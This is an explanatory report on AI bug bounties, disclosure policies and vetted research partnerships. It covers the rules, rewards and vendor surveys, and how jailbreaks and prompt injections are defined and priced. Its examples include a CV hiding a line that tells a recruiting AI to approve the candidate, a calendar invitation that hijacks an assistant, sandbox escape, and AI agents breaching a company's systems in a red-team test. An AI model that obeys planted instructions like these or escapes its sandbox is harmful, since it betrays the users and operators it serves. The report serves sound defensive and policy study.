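# Bug bounties and research partnerships for AI systems, and whether they reduce malicious exploitation

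## What AI bug bounties are and how they could reduce attacks

In an AI bug bounty, the developer of an AI system pays outsiders to report weaknesses in it, under published or agreed rules. The idea comes from conventional software, where companies have paid for reports of security flaws since the 1990s. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all run bounties that cover AI systems in some form, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026). Part of their appeal is the hope, expressed in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), that payment gives hackers a reason to report what they find rather than use it maliciously.

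A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public statement of how to report a weakness and what the organisation promises in return, usually without payment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to publish such policies in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020). Agencies must list the systems outsiders may test, the kinds of testing allowed and where to send reports, and must promise not to pursue people who test in good faith. CISA left bounties optional. These terms are not always used in the same way. A White House budget office memorandum of the same date groups open policies, paid bounties and penetration testing under one heading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*. For AI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute refer to "safeguard bypass" bounty programmes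 and disclosure programmes, Professional Security reports.

A partnership programme gives selected outside researchers access, credits, funding or contracts to test or defend systems. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a voluntary arrangement in which government specialists work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. Some schemes combine features of bounties and partnerships. In its jailbreak bounty, for example, Anthropic pays per finding but chooses who may take part.

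### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher notices that OpenAI's website sometimes shows customers each other's invoices. OpenAI's bounty rules, published on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for clients, require her to stop testing as soon as she sees other people's data, report the flaw immediately and delete her copies of the data. A useful report describes the flaw, its location and its likely impact, with enough technical detail for someone else to reproduce it.

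Triage comes next: incoming reports are sorted into valid, duplicate and invalid, and the valid ones are ranked by severity. This can be slow. Aaron Portnoy did triage in the 2000s for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. In an oral history by Duo Security, he recalled installing the affected software, tracing the cause of each flaw, checking that an attacker could use it and proposing a price. Modern platforms can be quicker. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, SC Media reported Bugcrowd data showing that about three quarters of submissions were accepted or rejected within three hours, and that 14 findings were rewarded on the first day.

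If the report is valid, engineers fix the flaw and tell the researcher. CISA also requires federal agencies to check whether anyone has already exploited the flaw and, if so, to treat the matter as a breach. Payment depends mainly on severity. OpenAI gives credit only to the first person who reports a flaw that leads to a change in its code or configuration.

Researchers publish their findings last, because releasing details before a fix would help attackers. OpenAI asks researchers to keep their findings private until its security team agrees to release them, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Anthropic is stricter about jailbreaks. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and need Anthropic's consent to describe even the jailbreaks it has already resolved.

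### History

In 1983 a startup called Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle, or "Bug", to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, according to *Bounties Mount for Bugs* in Communications of the ACM. Few companies did the same. Netscape offered cash and merchandise in 1995 for security flaws in a test version of its web browser, and Mozilla, another browser maker, began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004. Around the same time, the security firm iDefense and then the Zero Day Initiative started buying flaws in other companies' products. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest first held in 2007, the Zero Day Initiative paid $10,000 for the flaw the winners used to break into an Apple laptop.

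Bug bounty rewards stayed near $500 until Google offered $1,337 in 2010 and Mozilla responded by offering $3,000, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*. From 2012 companies could have Bugcrowd or its rival HackerOne run their bounty programmes, and in 2016 the US Department of Defense used HackerOne for its Hack the Pentagon programme.

Twitter applied the bug bounty format to AI in 2021. Users had complained that the software that cropped their pictures favoured white faces, and the company's own tests confirmed unequal treatment. Twitter gave contestants the cropping model's code and offered $7,000 in prizes for showing what harm it could do (Tech Brew, 2021). In the week-long contest, they found that the model also disadvantaged elderly people, disabled people and Arabic text, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping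 algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). The model caused these harms in ordinary use, without an attacker exploiting it, so the contest gives no evidence on whether payment redirects attackers.

Later that year Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, proposed bounties for bias and safety flaws in AI generally. They argued that software bounties had turned a hostile relationship between researchers and companies into one that served both, because researchers got paid and companies got time to fix a flaw before the public heard of it.

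OpenAI (2023) launched its bug bounty programme on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It covered conventional security flaws in OpenAI's services but excluded jailbreaks because, according to the launch rules quoted by TechTarget, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In August 2024, Anthropic instead invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. Axios reported at the time that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. OpenAI (2026) later opened a second public bounty that accepts some prompt injections, but it keeps jailbreaks for occasional private campaigns.

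Most AI companies are far from this stage. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a weakness.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer's rules forbid. For example, a library's chatbot might be forbidden to reveal the endings of detective novels. A reader who finds a wording that makes it name the murderer has jailbroken it. The jailbreak is narrow if it works for only one novel, and universal if the same method works for every novel and for everything else the chatbot must keep secret.

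Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also distinguishes narrow jailbreaks from universal ones, and pays for the universal ones. A narrow jailbreak may yield one answer, but somebody working on a dangerous project needs many answers in a row. Anthropic therefore tests each submitted method against a set of harmful biological questions that it shows only to accepted participants.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants text that an AI system reads and follows as if it came from its user, who is usually the victim. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025). A recruiter uses an AI system to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview. He needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond submitting a CV that it will read.

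### Why these weaknesses are hard to patch

Programmers can often fix a flaw in conventional software completely. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent every variant of this attack by sending their own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

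Language models do not separate instructions from outside material. As David C explains, a model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the outside material or train the model to give it less weight, which makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. Blocking known phrases achieves little because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

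Model behaviour is also probabilistic, so the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's 2026 rules account for this by requiring that a prompt injection work at least half the time to qualify. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a fix cuts p from 50% to 5%, an attacker who can try 20 times still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting repeated attempts and monitoring for them may therefore matter as much as changing the model.

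Fixing a reported flaw often means retraining the model or a filter that screens its inputs and outputs. Engineers collect examples of the reported method and its variants, train on them and test the result. They need to train enough to block close variants, but not so much that the system refuses harmless questions.

Reports can still be useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that the larger problem is that people lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. This is compatible with OpenAI's 2023 objection if a "fix" means stopping the reported method and close variants, rather than preventing people from finding new jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested could still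 be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

Developers can limit the harm from some prompt injections with a specific fix outside the model. If an assistant reads email from strangers, its developer can block it from sending files or spending money while it does so. Instructions planted in an email may still fool the assistant, but the attacker gains much less.

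### Diversion and pre-emption

Bounties could reduce attacks in two ways. Diversion occurs when someone who would have exploited a weakness or sold it to attackers reports it instead. Pre-emption occurs when the developer fixes a reported weakness before an attacker finds or uses it, regardless of who reported it.

Lucas Adamski, Mozilla's former director of security engineering, told Duo Security that the company's bug bounty was trying to compete directly for sellers with an underground market that might pay $10,000, $100,000 or more. Mozilla could offer far less because underground buyers wanted a finished attack tool and exclusive use of it, which took much more work and perhaps some moral compromise. Dino Dai Zovi, who won the first Pwn2Own with a friend, pointed to the danger of doing business with organised crime. Their reasoning is plausible, but neither man names a seller who switched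 from the underground market to a bounty.

The argument that bounties pre-empt attacks depends on rediscovery, which is when a second person independently finds the same weakness. Pedram Amini, who worked on the iDefense and Zero Day Initiative schemes, remembered three researchers in different parts of the world submitting the same flaw at about the same time. One of the three could just as easily have been an attacker, and a report from either of the others would then have led to a fix that made the flaw useless for an attack.

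Charlie Miller's experience illustrates the difference between the two mechanisms. Miller, a four-time Pwn2Own winner, once prepared two attacks on Apple's Safari browser and then learned that the rules allowed him only one win. He saw little to gain from reporting the second attack and had no intention of giving it to a criminal, so he did nothing with it. A year later the attack still worked, and he won with it. A bounty might have brought the repair forward by a year, but it would not have diverted an attacker, because Miller was never going to attack anyone.

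Diversion only works on finders who are willing either to report a weakness or to exploit or sell it. They have to know about the programme, qualify for it and hold a weakness within its scope. The money, credit and legal safety on offer have to outweigh what an attack or a sale would bring. Finders must also forgo the attack or sale, because someone who collects a bounty and sells the same flaw elsewhere has not been diverted. Diversion is harder with jailbreaks, since someone who wants the forbidden answers for their own project may have little interest in cash. Anthropic also wants its programme to be a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Those reports come too late to divert whoever published the method, but a quick fix may still stop others from using it.

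Pre-emption does not depend on the reporter's motives. It works only if honest researchers and attackers tend to find the same weaknesses, the report comes first, the fix holds, and attackers have no equally easy alternative. Suppose researchers report 100 weaknesses, of which attackers would have found ten. If the developer fixes six of those ten in time, and attackers find another way in for three of the six, the 100 reports have blocked three weaknesses that attackers could not easily replace. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of valid reports is a poor measure of attacks prevented.

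AI raises these odds in some ways and lowers them in others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update it for every user at once, whereas makers of conventional software often have to wait for customers to install a patch. But attackers can easily reword a prompt that has been blocked, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Possible side effects

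A bounty may attract attackers. CISA notes that a reward can draw in people who would not otherwise have looked for weaknesses, and that low-quality reports may also increase. This happened to OpenAI in 2023. In The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, the founder of Bugcrowd described the first response as "noisy", with many newcomers who were not yet finding critical flaws. His company offered them training. Most such people are presumably harmless, but a few may keep their findings to themselves or misuse their skills. Permitting probing also makes it harder to tell an attacker from a researcher. Selecting participants reduces both risks but excludes some of the people a developer might hope to divert from attacks.

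The other danger is that a company comes to rely on outsiders it pays only for results, and spends less on its own testing before release. Avin and colleagues anticipated this and insisted that bounties should not shift the burden away from developers. *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, draws on interviews with hackers to argue that companies already depend on gig workers with little job security to fix flaws in conventional software.

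Outsiders would find it hard to detect crowding out. Miller and two colleagues once campaigned under the slogan "No More Free Bugs", and he recalled that many researchers stopped reporting. He said the companies were pleased because they had fewer fixes to issue and their products looked safer. A fall in reports can therefore mean fewer weaknesses or fewer people reporting them, and a rise can mean better outside testing or worse testing inside the company. Anyone interpreting payment records, interviews and breach figures has to account for these side effects and for the separate conditions for diversion and pre-emption.

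## What public programmes pay for and exclude

A bounty can divert or pre-empt an attack only if its rules cover the weakness the attacker would use. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of those rules. Its survey of 264 AI vendors is also the source of the 36% figure given earlier for companies with no reporting channel.

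### The survey of 264 vendors

The researchers took their list of vendors from Gartner, a market research company that catalogues AI products in nine categories. They included makers of models, applications and development tools, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched bounty platforms, the web and the vendor's own site for a way to report a weakness. They found one for 168 vendors and none for the other 96. About 40% of all vendors paid for reports, and 16% published a disclosure policy without payment. Another 8% gave little more than an email address.

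Only 48 of the 264 vendors that accept reports, or 18%, mentioned AI weaknesses or products in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant passages from those 48 policies into 422 short units and labelled each one by theme. To check the labels, two of them separately labelled the same 100 units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so the labels depended little on who applied them.

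They also compared archived versions of the policies up to August 2025. The earliest change they found was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024.

Only 8% of companies that provide AI models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues point out that these platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot on the open internet. The 36% figure may therefore overstate how many easily attacked systems lack a channel.

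The study sorts the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive** (46 vendors, 17%). These vendors say which AI reports they want. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain in some detail what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, simply add AI products or weaknesses to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI reports to a separate channel that does not pay.
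- **Silent** (115 vendors, 44%). These vendors accept reports but do not mention AI.
- **Restrictive** (103 vendors, 39%). These vendors either refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, because 96 of the 103 vendors in that category have no channel for reporting any kind of weakness. Only seven refuse AI reports specifically, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary.

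Silent vendors may also be more receptive than their policies suggest. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had a policy that did not mention AI weaknesses, but it fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as browsing the web or editing files. Another 49 silent vendors receive reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which let researchers mark a submission as an AI weakness. Researchers can report weaknesses to these companies but cannot know beforehand whether the companies will accept them, which may affect whether they think a report is worth the effort.

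### Which weaknesses vendors accept

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of AI weakness. The table gives their counts for eight types. Model extraction means copying a model or working out its internal parameters. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce a wrong result. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

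| Weakness | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as 17% in one place and 14% in another. The counts support 14%, since one of seven mentions is an acceptance. Dividing that one acceptance by the six exclusions gives 17%.

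These percentages rest on very few policies. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaking comes from 11 mentions, so at least 95% of the 264 vendors did not mention jailbreaks at all. If two of the eight exclusions became acceptances, the rate would rise to 45%. The counts also give a small travel site the same weight as Google, although an exclusion by Google affects far more users. The percentages are therefore better evidence of why vendors set their rules than of how the industry treats any one weakness.

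Vendors accepted AI weaknesses defined by a resulting security breach, such as access to another customer's data or a breakdown in the system's permissions, in 29 of 32 policy mentions. They were much less willing to accept weaknesses defined by what a model writes. Piao and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a vendor should pay to stop a leak of customer data whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt injection.

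Vendors therefore exclude many of the problems that reach the news. Among about 320 public incidents the researchers examined involving companies in their sample, 41% concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. However, the incident database relies heavily on media coverage, which favours visible failures over attacks that companies quietly fix. Many of the incidents also had no attacker. A chatbot that gives a customer false information is a real problem, but paying people to report it would not redirect anyone from crime.

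Most vendors that pay for AI weaknesses price them like other flaws. Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI weaknesses, 20 used their ordinary price list. Nine paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI weakness than for the most serious conventional flaws.

### The rules of individual programmes

OpenAI runs two public programmes, one of which is a security bounty for flaws in its services. The bounty's rules on Bugcrowd exclude the content of a model's answers unless it has a security effect that OpenAI can verify directly. ChatGPT runs code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps programs away from OpenAI's other systems. A researcher earns nothing for getting ChatGPT to run code there, because the product is supposed to do that, but getting code to run outside the sandbox exposes a security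 flaw.

The other programme, which OpenAI opened on 25 March 2026, covers safety problems that may not count as security flaws. It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or reveal private information. It also accepts reports of OpenAI agents performing forbidden actions on the company's website at scale, models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning, and users evading bans and controls against automated accounts. Staff may transfer reports between the two programmes. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI offered up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems if the report recommended a remedy. The top security bounty was $100,000 when the safety programme opened.

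Google's rules are similar, as summarised in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google prioritises attacks that make its AI systems take harmful actions or leak a user's sensitive information. For instance, an attacker might send someone a calendar invitation containing text that makes the recipient's AI assistant act in ways the recipient never intended. Google also pays for reports of attacks that steal a model's complete parameters or block other people's access to an AI service. The reward, at most $20,000, depends partly on the product, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research and note-taking tool. Google does not pay for hallucinations or for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

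Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor by August 2025, according to a survey by Piao and colleagues. Most of those revisions concerned how it assesses reports and sets payments for them. It published a separate severity table for AI systems and accepted adversarial examples, which it defined as inputs that reliably cause a highly unexpected output. In 2023, Microsoft and Google were the first vendors in the survey to state that model extraction was in scope.

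Anthropic has a security bounty and a separate programme for universal jailbreaks. Researchers can join the jailbreak programme only by invitation or successful application. Anthropic also encourages reports of any safety concern about its Claude models, so anyone can report a jailbreak, but only accepted participants can expect the advertised reward.

OpenAI's and Google's public programmes mostly pay for attacks that affect someone other than the attacker or expose the company's own secrets. They seldom pay for jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give them a forbidden answer. Someone who finds a way to steal strangers' email through an AI assistant can therefore be paid to report it to a public programme instead of using it, an option that someone with a jailbreak usually lacks.

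### The dispute over jailbreaks

According to Piao and colleagues, Google says it excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI similarly says in its security rules that problems with model behaviour usually need substantial research, so people should report them through a feedback form, without payment. In its safety rules, OpenAI adds that some jailbreaks are trivial, such as those that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine.

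Other vendors give related reasons for excluding AI weaknesses in general. Eight told researchers that a problem had to have a demonstrable impact, and seven described some reported "attacks" as expected behaviour. GitHub said it accepted a low level of risk to make its product more usable.

The forum post argues that these exclusions go too far when a model's answer is dangerous. It says every major AI company should pay for examples of a model giving substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also have companies pay when a model tries to help with something obviously very harmful but gets the facts wrong. The post argues that a terrorist group may need only one successful jailbreak, and that companies can learn from each example when they build later safeguards. A language model could grade the reports against fixed criteria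 to limit the cost of checking more of them.

Google's point about the user's own session is convincing for a rude joke, since only the person who asked for it sees it. It is much weaker for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, because the potential victims are outside the session. The argument about feasibility is also incomplete, because a company can pay for jailbreaks without expecting to eliminate them all, just as it can pay for software flaws without expecting perfect software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, which gives companies a reason to pay for at least the serious ones.

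OpenAI's public rules exclude jailbreaks, but the company evidently considers some worth paying for. In July 2026, it raised its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological questions from $25,000 to $50,000 within a private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

Companies still have good reasons not to offer the public a reward for every jailbreak. Because prompts are easy to reword, an open offer could bring in thousands of reports that each lead to a very small improvement. Staff would also have to decide whether the model's answer in each report was dangerous, which may require expert knowledge and test questions that the company cannot safely publish. A language model could do some of the sorting, but someone would have to check its decisions so that the company did not pay for convincing but invalid reports.

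These problems are less serious if a company pays only for the most dangerous jailbreaks, which is close to what the post requests. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who may take part. The post proposes letting people without a professional record qualify for private programmes by demonstrating their methods in a test environment, under a confidentiality agreement. This would admit some skilled amateurs whom the current rules exclude. It might also admit people with bad intentions, although the test environment would contain no sensitive information.

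Piao and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend that vendors at least monitor harmful output and provide a dedicated way to report it, but they do not argue that vendors should pay for these reports. They compare AI models with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to refuse to correct abusive messages. They also observe that vendors who describe some weaknesses as impossible to fix directly come close to admitting that they sell products they cannot fully secure.

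### 0DIN, a third-party buyer

Mozilla's 0DIN programme buys weaknesses in other companies' AI systems, including jailbreaks. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed payments of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards to produce restricted content. It covered 12 OpenAI models, nine Anthropic products and four Google models, along with systems from Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others. Someone with a jailbreak that OpenAI's public programmes would reject could therefore try to sell it legally to 0DIN.

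0DIN runs a public jailbreak bounty that excludes some topics, depending on the model. It does not accept jailbreaks that make Claude models discuss illicit substances. For xAI's Grok models, it excludes both illicit substances and copyright violations. Neither exclusion applies to the OpenAI and Google models on its list.

Its prices follow the same order as those of other programmes, with more money for breaking into a system than for obtaining forbidden text:

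- $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters or details of its architecture
- $5,000 for planting harmful or misleading material in the data a model uses or produces
- $2,500 for using a model's ability to run code or tools to escape its sandbox
- $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that produces restricted content
- $100 for revealing a model's hidden instructions, although 0DIN marks this category as not applicable for every model it lists

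0DIN weakens the claim that a public bounty for jailbreaks is unworkable, but it may not prevent attacks. A sale to 0DIN can prevent an attack only if the model's developer learns the details and blocks the method, since 0DIN cannot change another company's model. A $1,000 payment is one fiftieth of what OpenAI offers privately for a universal jailbreak on biological questions. It may be enough for a hobbyist who would otherwise post a jailbreak online for free, but probably not for someone who wants the forbidden answers.

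### The dispute over reproducibility

OpenAI's safety programme requires that a prompt injection work at least half the time, but OpenAI gave no reason for this in its announcement. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, five other vendors, including Meta, cited poor reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI weaknesses.

According to the forum post, the 50% requirement is far too strict because a weakness can do great damage even if it works only once. Its main example is a terrorist group that needs a single successful jailbreak. The example fits poorly because the rule applies to the hijacking of agents, and OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks however often they work.

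The objection is stronger for the attacks that the rule does cover, because the success rate on one attempt is a poor guide to the danger when the attacker can easily reach many victims. Suppose an attacker plants text on a web page, and the text hijacks 2% of the agents that read it. OpenAI's rule would exclude this attack, but if 1,000 people's agents visit the page, the attacker can expect to hijack about 20 of them.

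A high threshold does make reports easier to check. Suppose engineers try to fix a weakness, then run the original attack ten times, and it fails every time. If the attack used to work half the time, the fix has probably helped, because ten failures in a row would otherwise happen only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). If the attack used to work only 2% of the time, ten failures are weak evidence, because they would happen about 82% of the time even if nothing had changed (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The engineers would need roughly 340 failures in a row to be as confident as in the first case.

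This is a drawback, but computers can repeat many tests automatically. OpenAI could also ask researchers for more evidence when an attack has a low success rate. An attack that works five times in 100 attempts is not a fluke, even though its success rate is well below 50%.

OpenAI may already allow some flexibility. The forum post quotes the programme's Bugcrowd rules, which accept high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. It is unclear how this fits with the 50% requirement in the announcement. A researcher whose attack works a third of the time might reasonably conclude that it does not qualify and never report it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating whether the lower standard applies to hijacked agents and how many successful attempts it wants to see.

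### How OpenAI calculates a security reward

OpenAI has raised its advertised security rewards twice since it launched its bug bounty programme. In March 2025, it increased the maximum for exceptional critical findings from $20,000 to $100,000, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. On 2 November 2026, it added bonuses and raised payments for less exceptional flaws. The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings rose more than fourfold on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Before bonuses, a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) or the platform developers use to build on its models can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional finding can still earn up to $100,000.

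OpenAI starts with a base amount set by the severity of the flaw and multiplies it by the bonuses that apply. Punto Informatico describes an example in which a researcher finds an exceptional flaw in a new ChatGPT feature, writes a high-quality report and belongs to the top loyalty tier. The new-feature multiplier is 1.30 and the quality multiplier is 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 = $149,500

OpenAI's total for the example is $171,925. Punto Informatico does not give the loyalty multiplier, but dividing the total by $149,500 gives exactly 1.15. The full calculation is therefore:

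$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

A second example supports this inference. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. Applying the same three multipliers to the $30,000 maximum for a critical flaw gives $51,577.50. OpenAI published both examples to explain the system, and neither total is a payment it has made.

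The new-feature bonus adds $30,000 in the first example and draws researchers to code that few people have examined. This could help them find flaws before attackers, who may be starting to examine the same code. The quality bonus rewards a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which helps engineers find the cause and fix it sooner. It may also discourage careless submissions. Clubic notes that curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some written with AI. OpenAI does not say that its new rules are a response to that problem.

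The loyalty bonus probably does less to divert attackers. It adds $22,425 to the first example, but Punto Informatico says it favours researchers who have taken part for longer. Someone with a first flaw to sell would not yet have reached the top tier. The bonus may still give established researchers a reason to keep reporting to OpenAI instead of working on another company's programme.

OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had received but not yet paid for. For rewards from the previous 30 days, it agreed to pay any difference in the base and loyalty amounts. Researchers therefore did not lose money by reporting shortly before the increase. Without such a rule, people who expected rates to rise might delay their reports, leaving flaws unfixed for longer.

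The severity rating can affect a reward much more than the bonuses do. All three bonuses together increase a payment by about 72%, whereas the maximum base reward for an exceptional finding is more than three times the maximum for an ordinary critical one. Punto Informatico gives a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of an exceptional finding, but it also reports that the company Parameter Labs received only $5,000 under the old rules for a flaw that exposed private chats. OpenAI sets the rating at its own discretion, so a researcher cannot rely on the advertised maximum when deciding whether to report or sell a flaw.

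## Partnerships that give vetted researchers access

In a partnership programme, the developer chooses researchers beforehand and supports them whether or not they find a weakness, whereas bounty hunters do the work before learning whether the company will pay for it. A partnership can therefore reach people before they have found anything, but only people the developer is prepared to trust. A bounty can attract a stranger who already knows of a weakness and is deciding what to do with it.

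Some partners use a developer's models to defend other software, some test the developer's own systems under contract, and some receive credits and grants for research.

### Vetted access to cyber-capable models

An AI model that can find flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, and its developer often cannot tell which is using it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may be a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a criminal planning a break-in, and safeguards strict enough to stop the criminal also obstruct the programmer.

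OpenAI had announced its plans for vetted access two months earlier, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Its models' success rate had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. The programme opened in February 2026 with an automated identity check, and in April OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

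The current tiers date from August, when OpenAI described them in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), and are part of a wider programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people whose authorised work includes building attacks to prove that a flaw is real.

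OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

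Blue access therefore makes almost no difference to someone who wants help building attacks. It may still be useful to defenders, because the test did not cover the routine defensive work that Blue is meant to unblock. But anyone tempted to bypass the safeguards because a model refuses advanced work would need Red access, which is harder to get. On another OpenAI test, which rewards finding serious flaws and reporting them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

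Individuals and organisations can both apply. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI's June 2026 guide for applicants, the company considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, along with the risks. Approval is not automatic, and buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee access to the specialised models.

Participants may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not share or resell their access, and they must keep the workspace they use for it separate from any service they offer to customers. OpenAI also monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements about it. Since 1 September 2026, it has required every individual account to use a hardware security key, a physical device needed to log in.

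By that month, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The organisations included cybersecurity companies, defence bodies and law enforcement. OpenAI did not say how many of the defenders worked independently, or how many applicants it had turned away.

Most of the results OpenAI has published come from its own staff. They used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and Google fixed a high-severity flaw as a result. SpecterOps, a security firm that also used the model, told OpenAI that it took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do over several weeks of occasional attempts. SpecterOps is not neutral, since OpenAI had hired it by March 2025 to simulate attacks on OpenAI.

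Anthropic has similar arrangements. Through Project Glasswing, it uses its most advanced models to strengthen its own systems and those of other organisations, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. It also verifies individual security users through its Cyber Verification Program. Security experts in the United States and Britain consider its Claude Mythos model a meaningful improvement at finding software flaws, CyberScoop reports, although they still debate its practical effect.

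### Contracted testing

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security startup, would join its next "security sprint" and work with its staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. In the previous sprint, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to finding and fixing flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. This is some evidence against the worry that companies will use outsiders to replace their own testing. OpenAI was still planning the new sprint when it announced it, so it had no results to report.

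Cathedral had recently broken into Anthropic's systems and reported it through Anthropic's bug bounty. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for several days without success, then deployed AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of this before Cathedral reported it, and accused the firm of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

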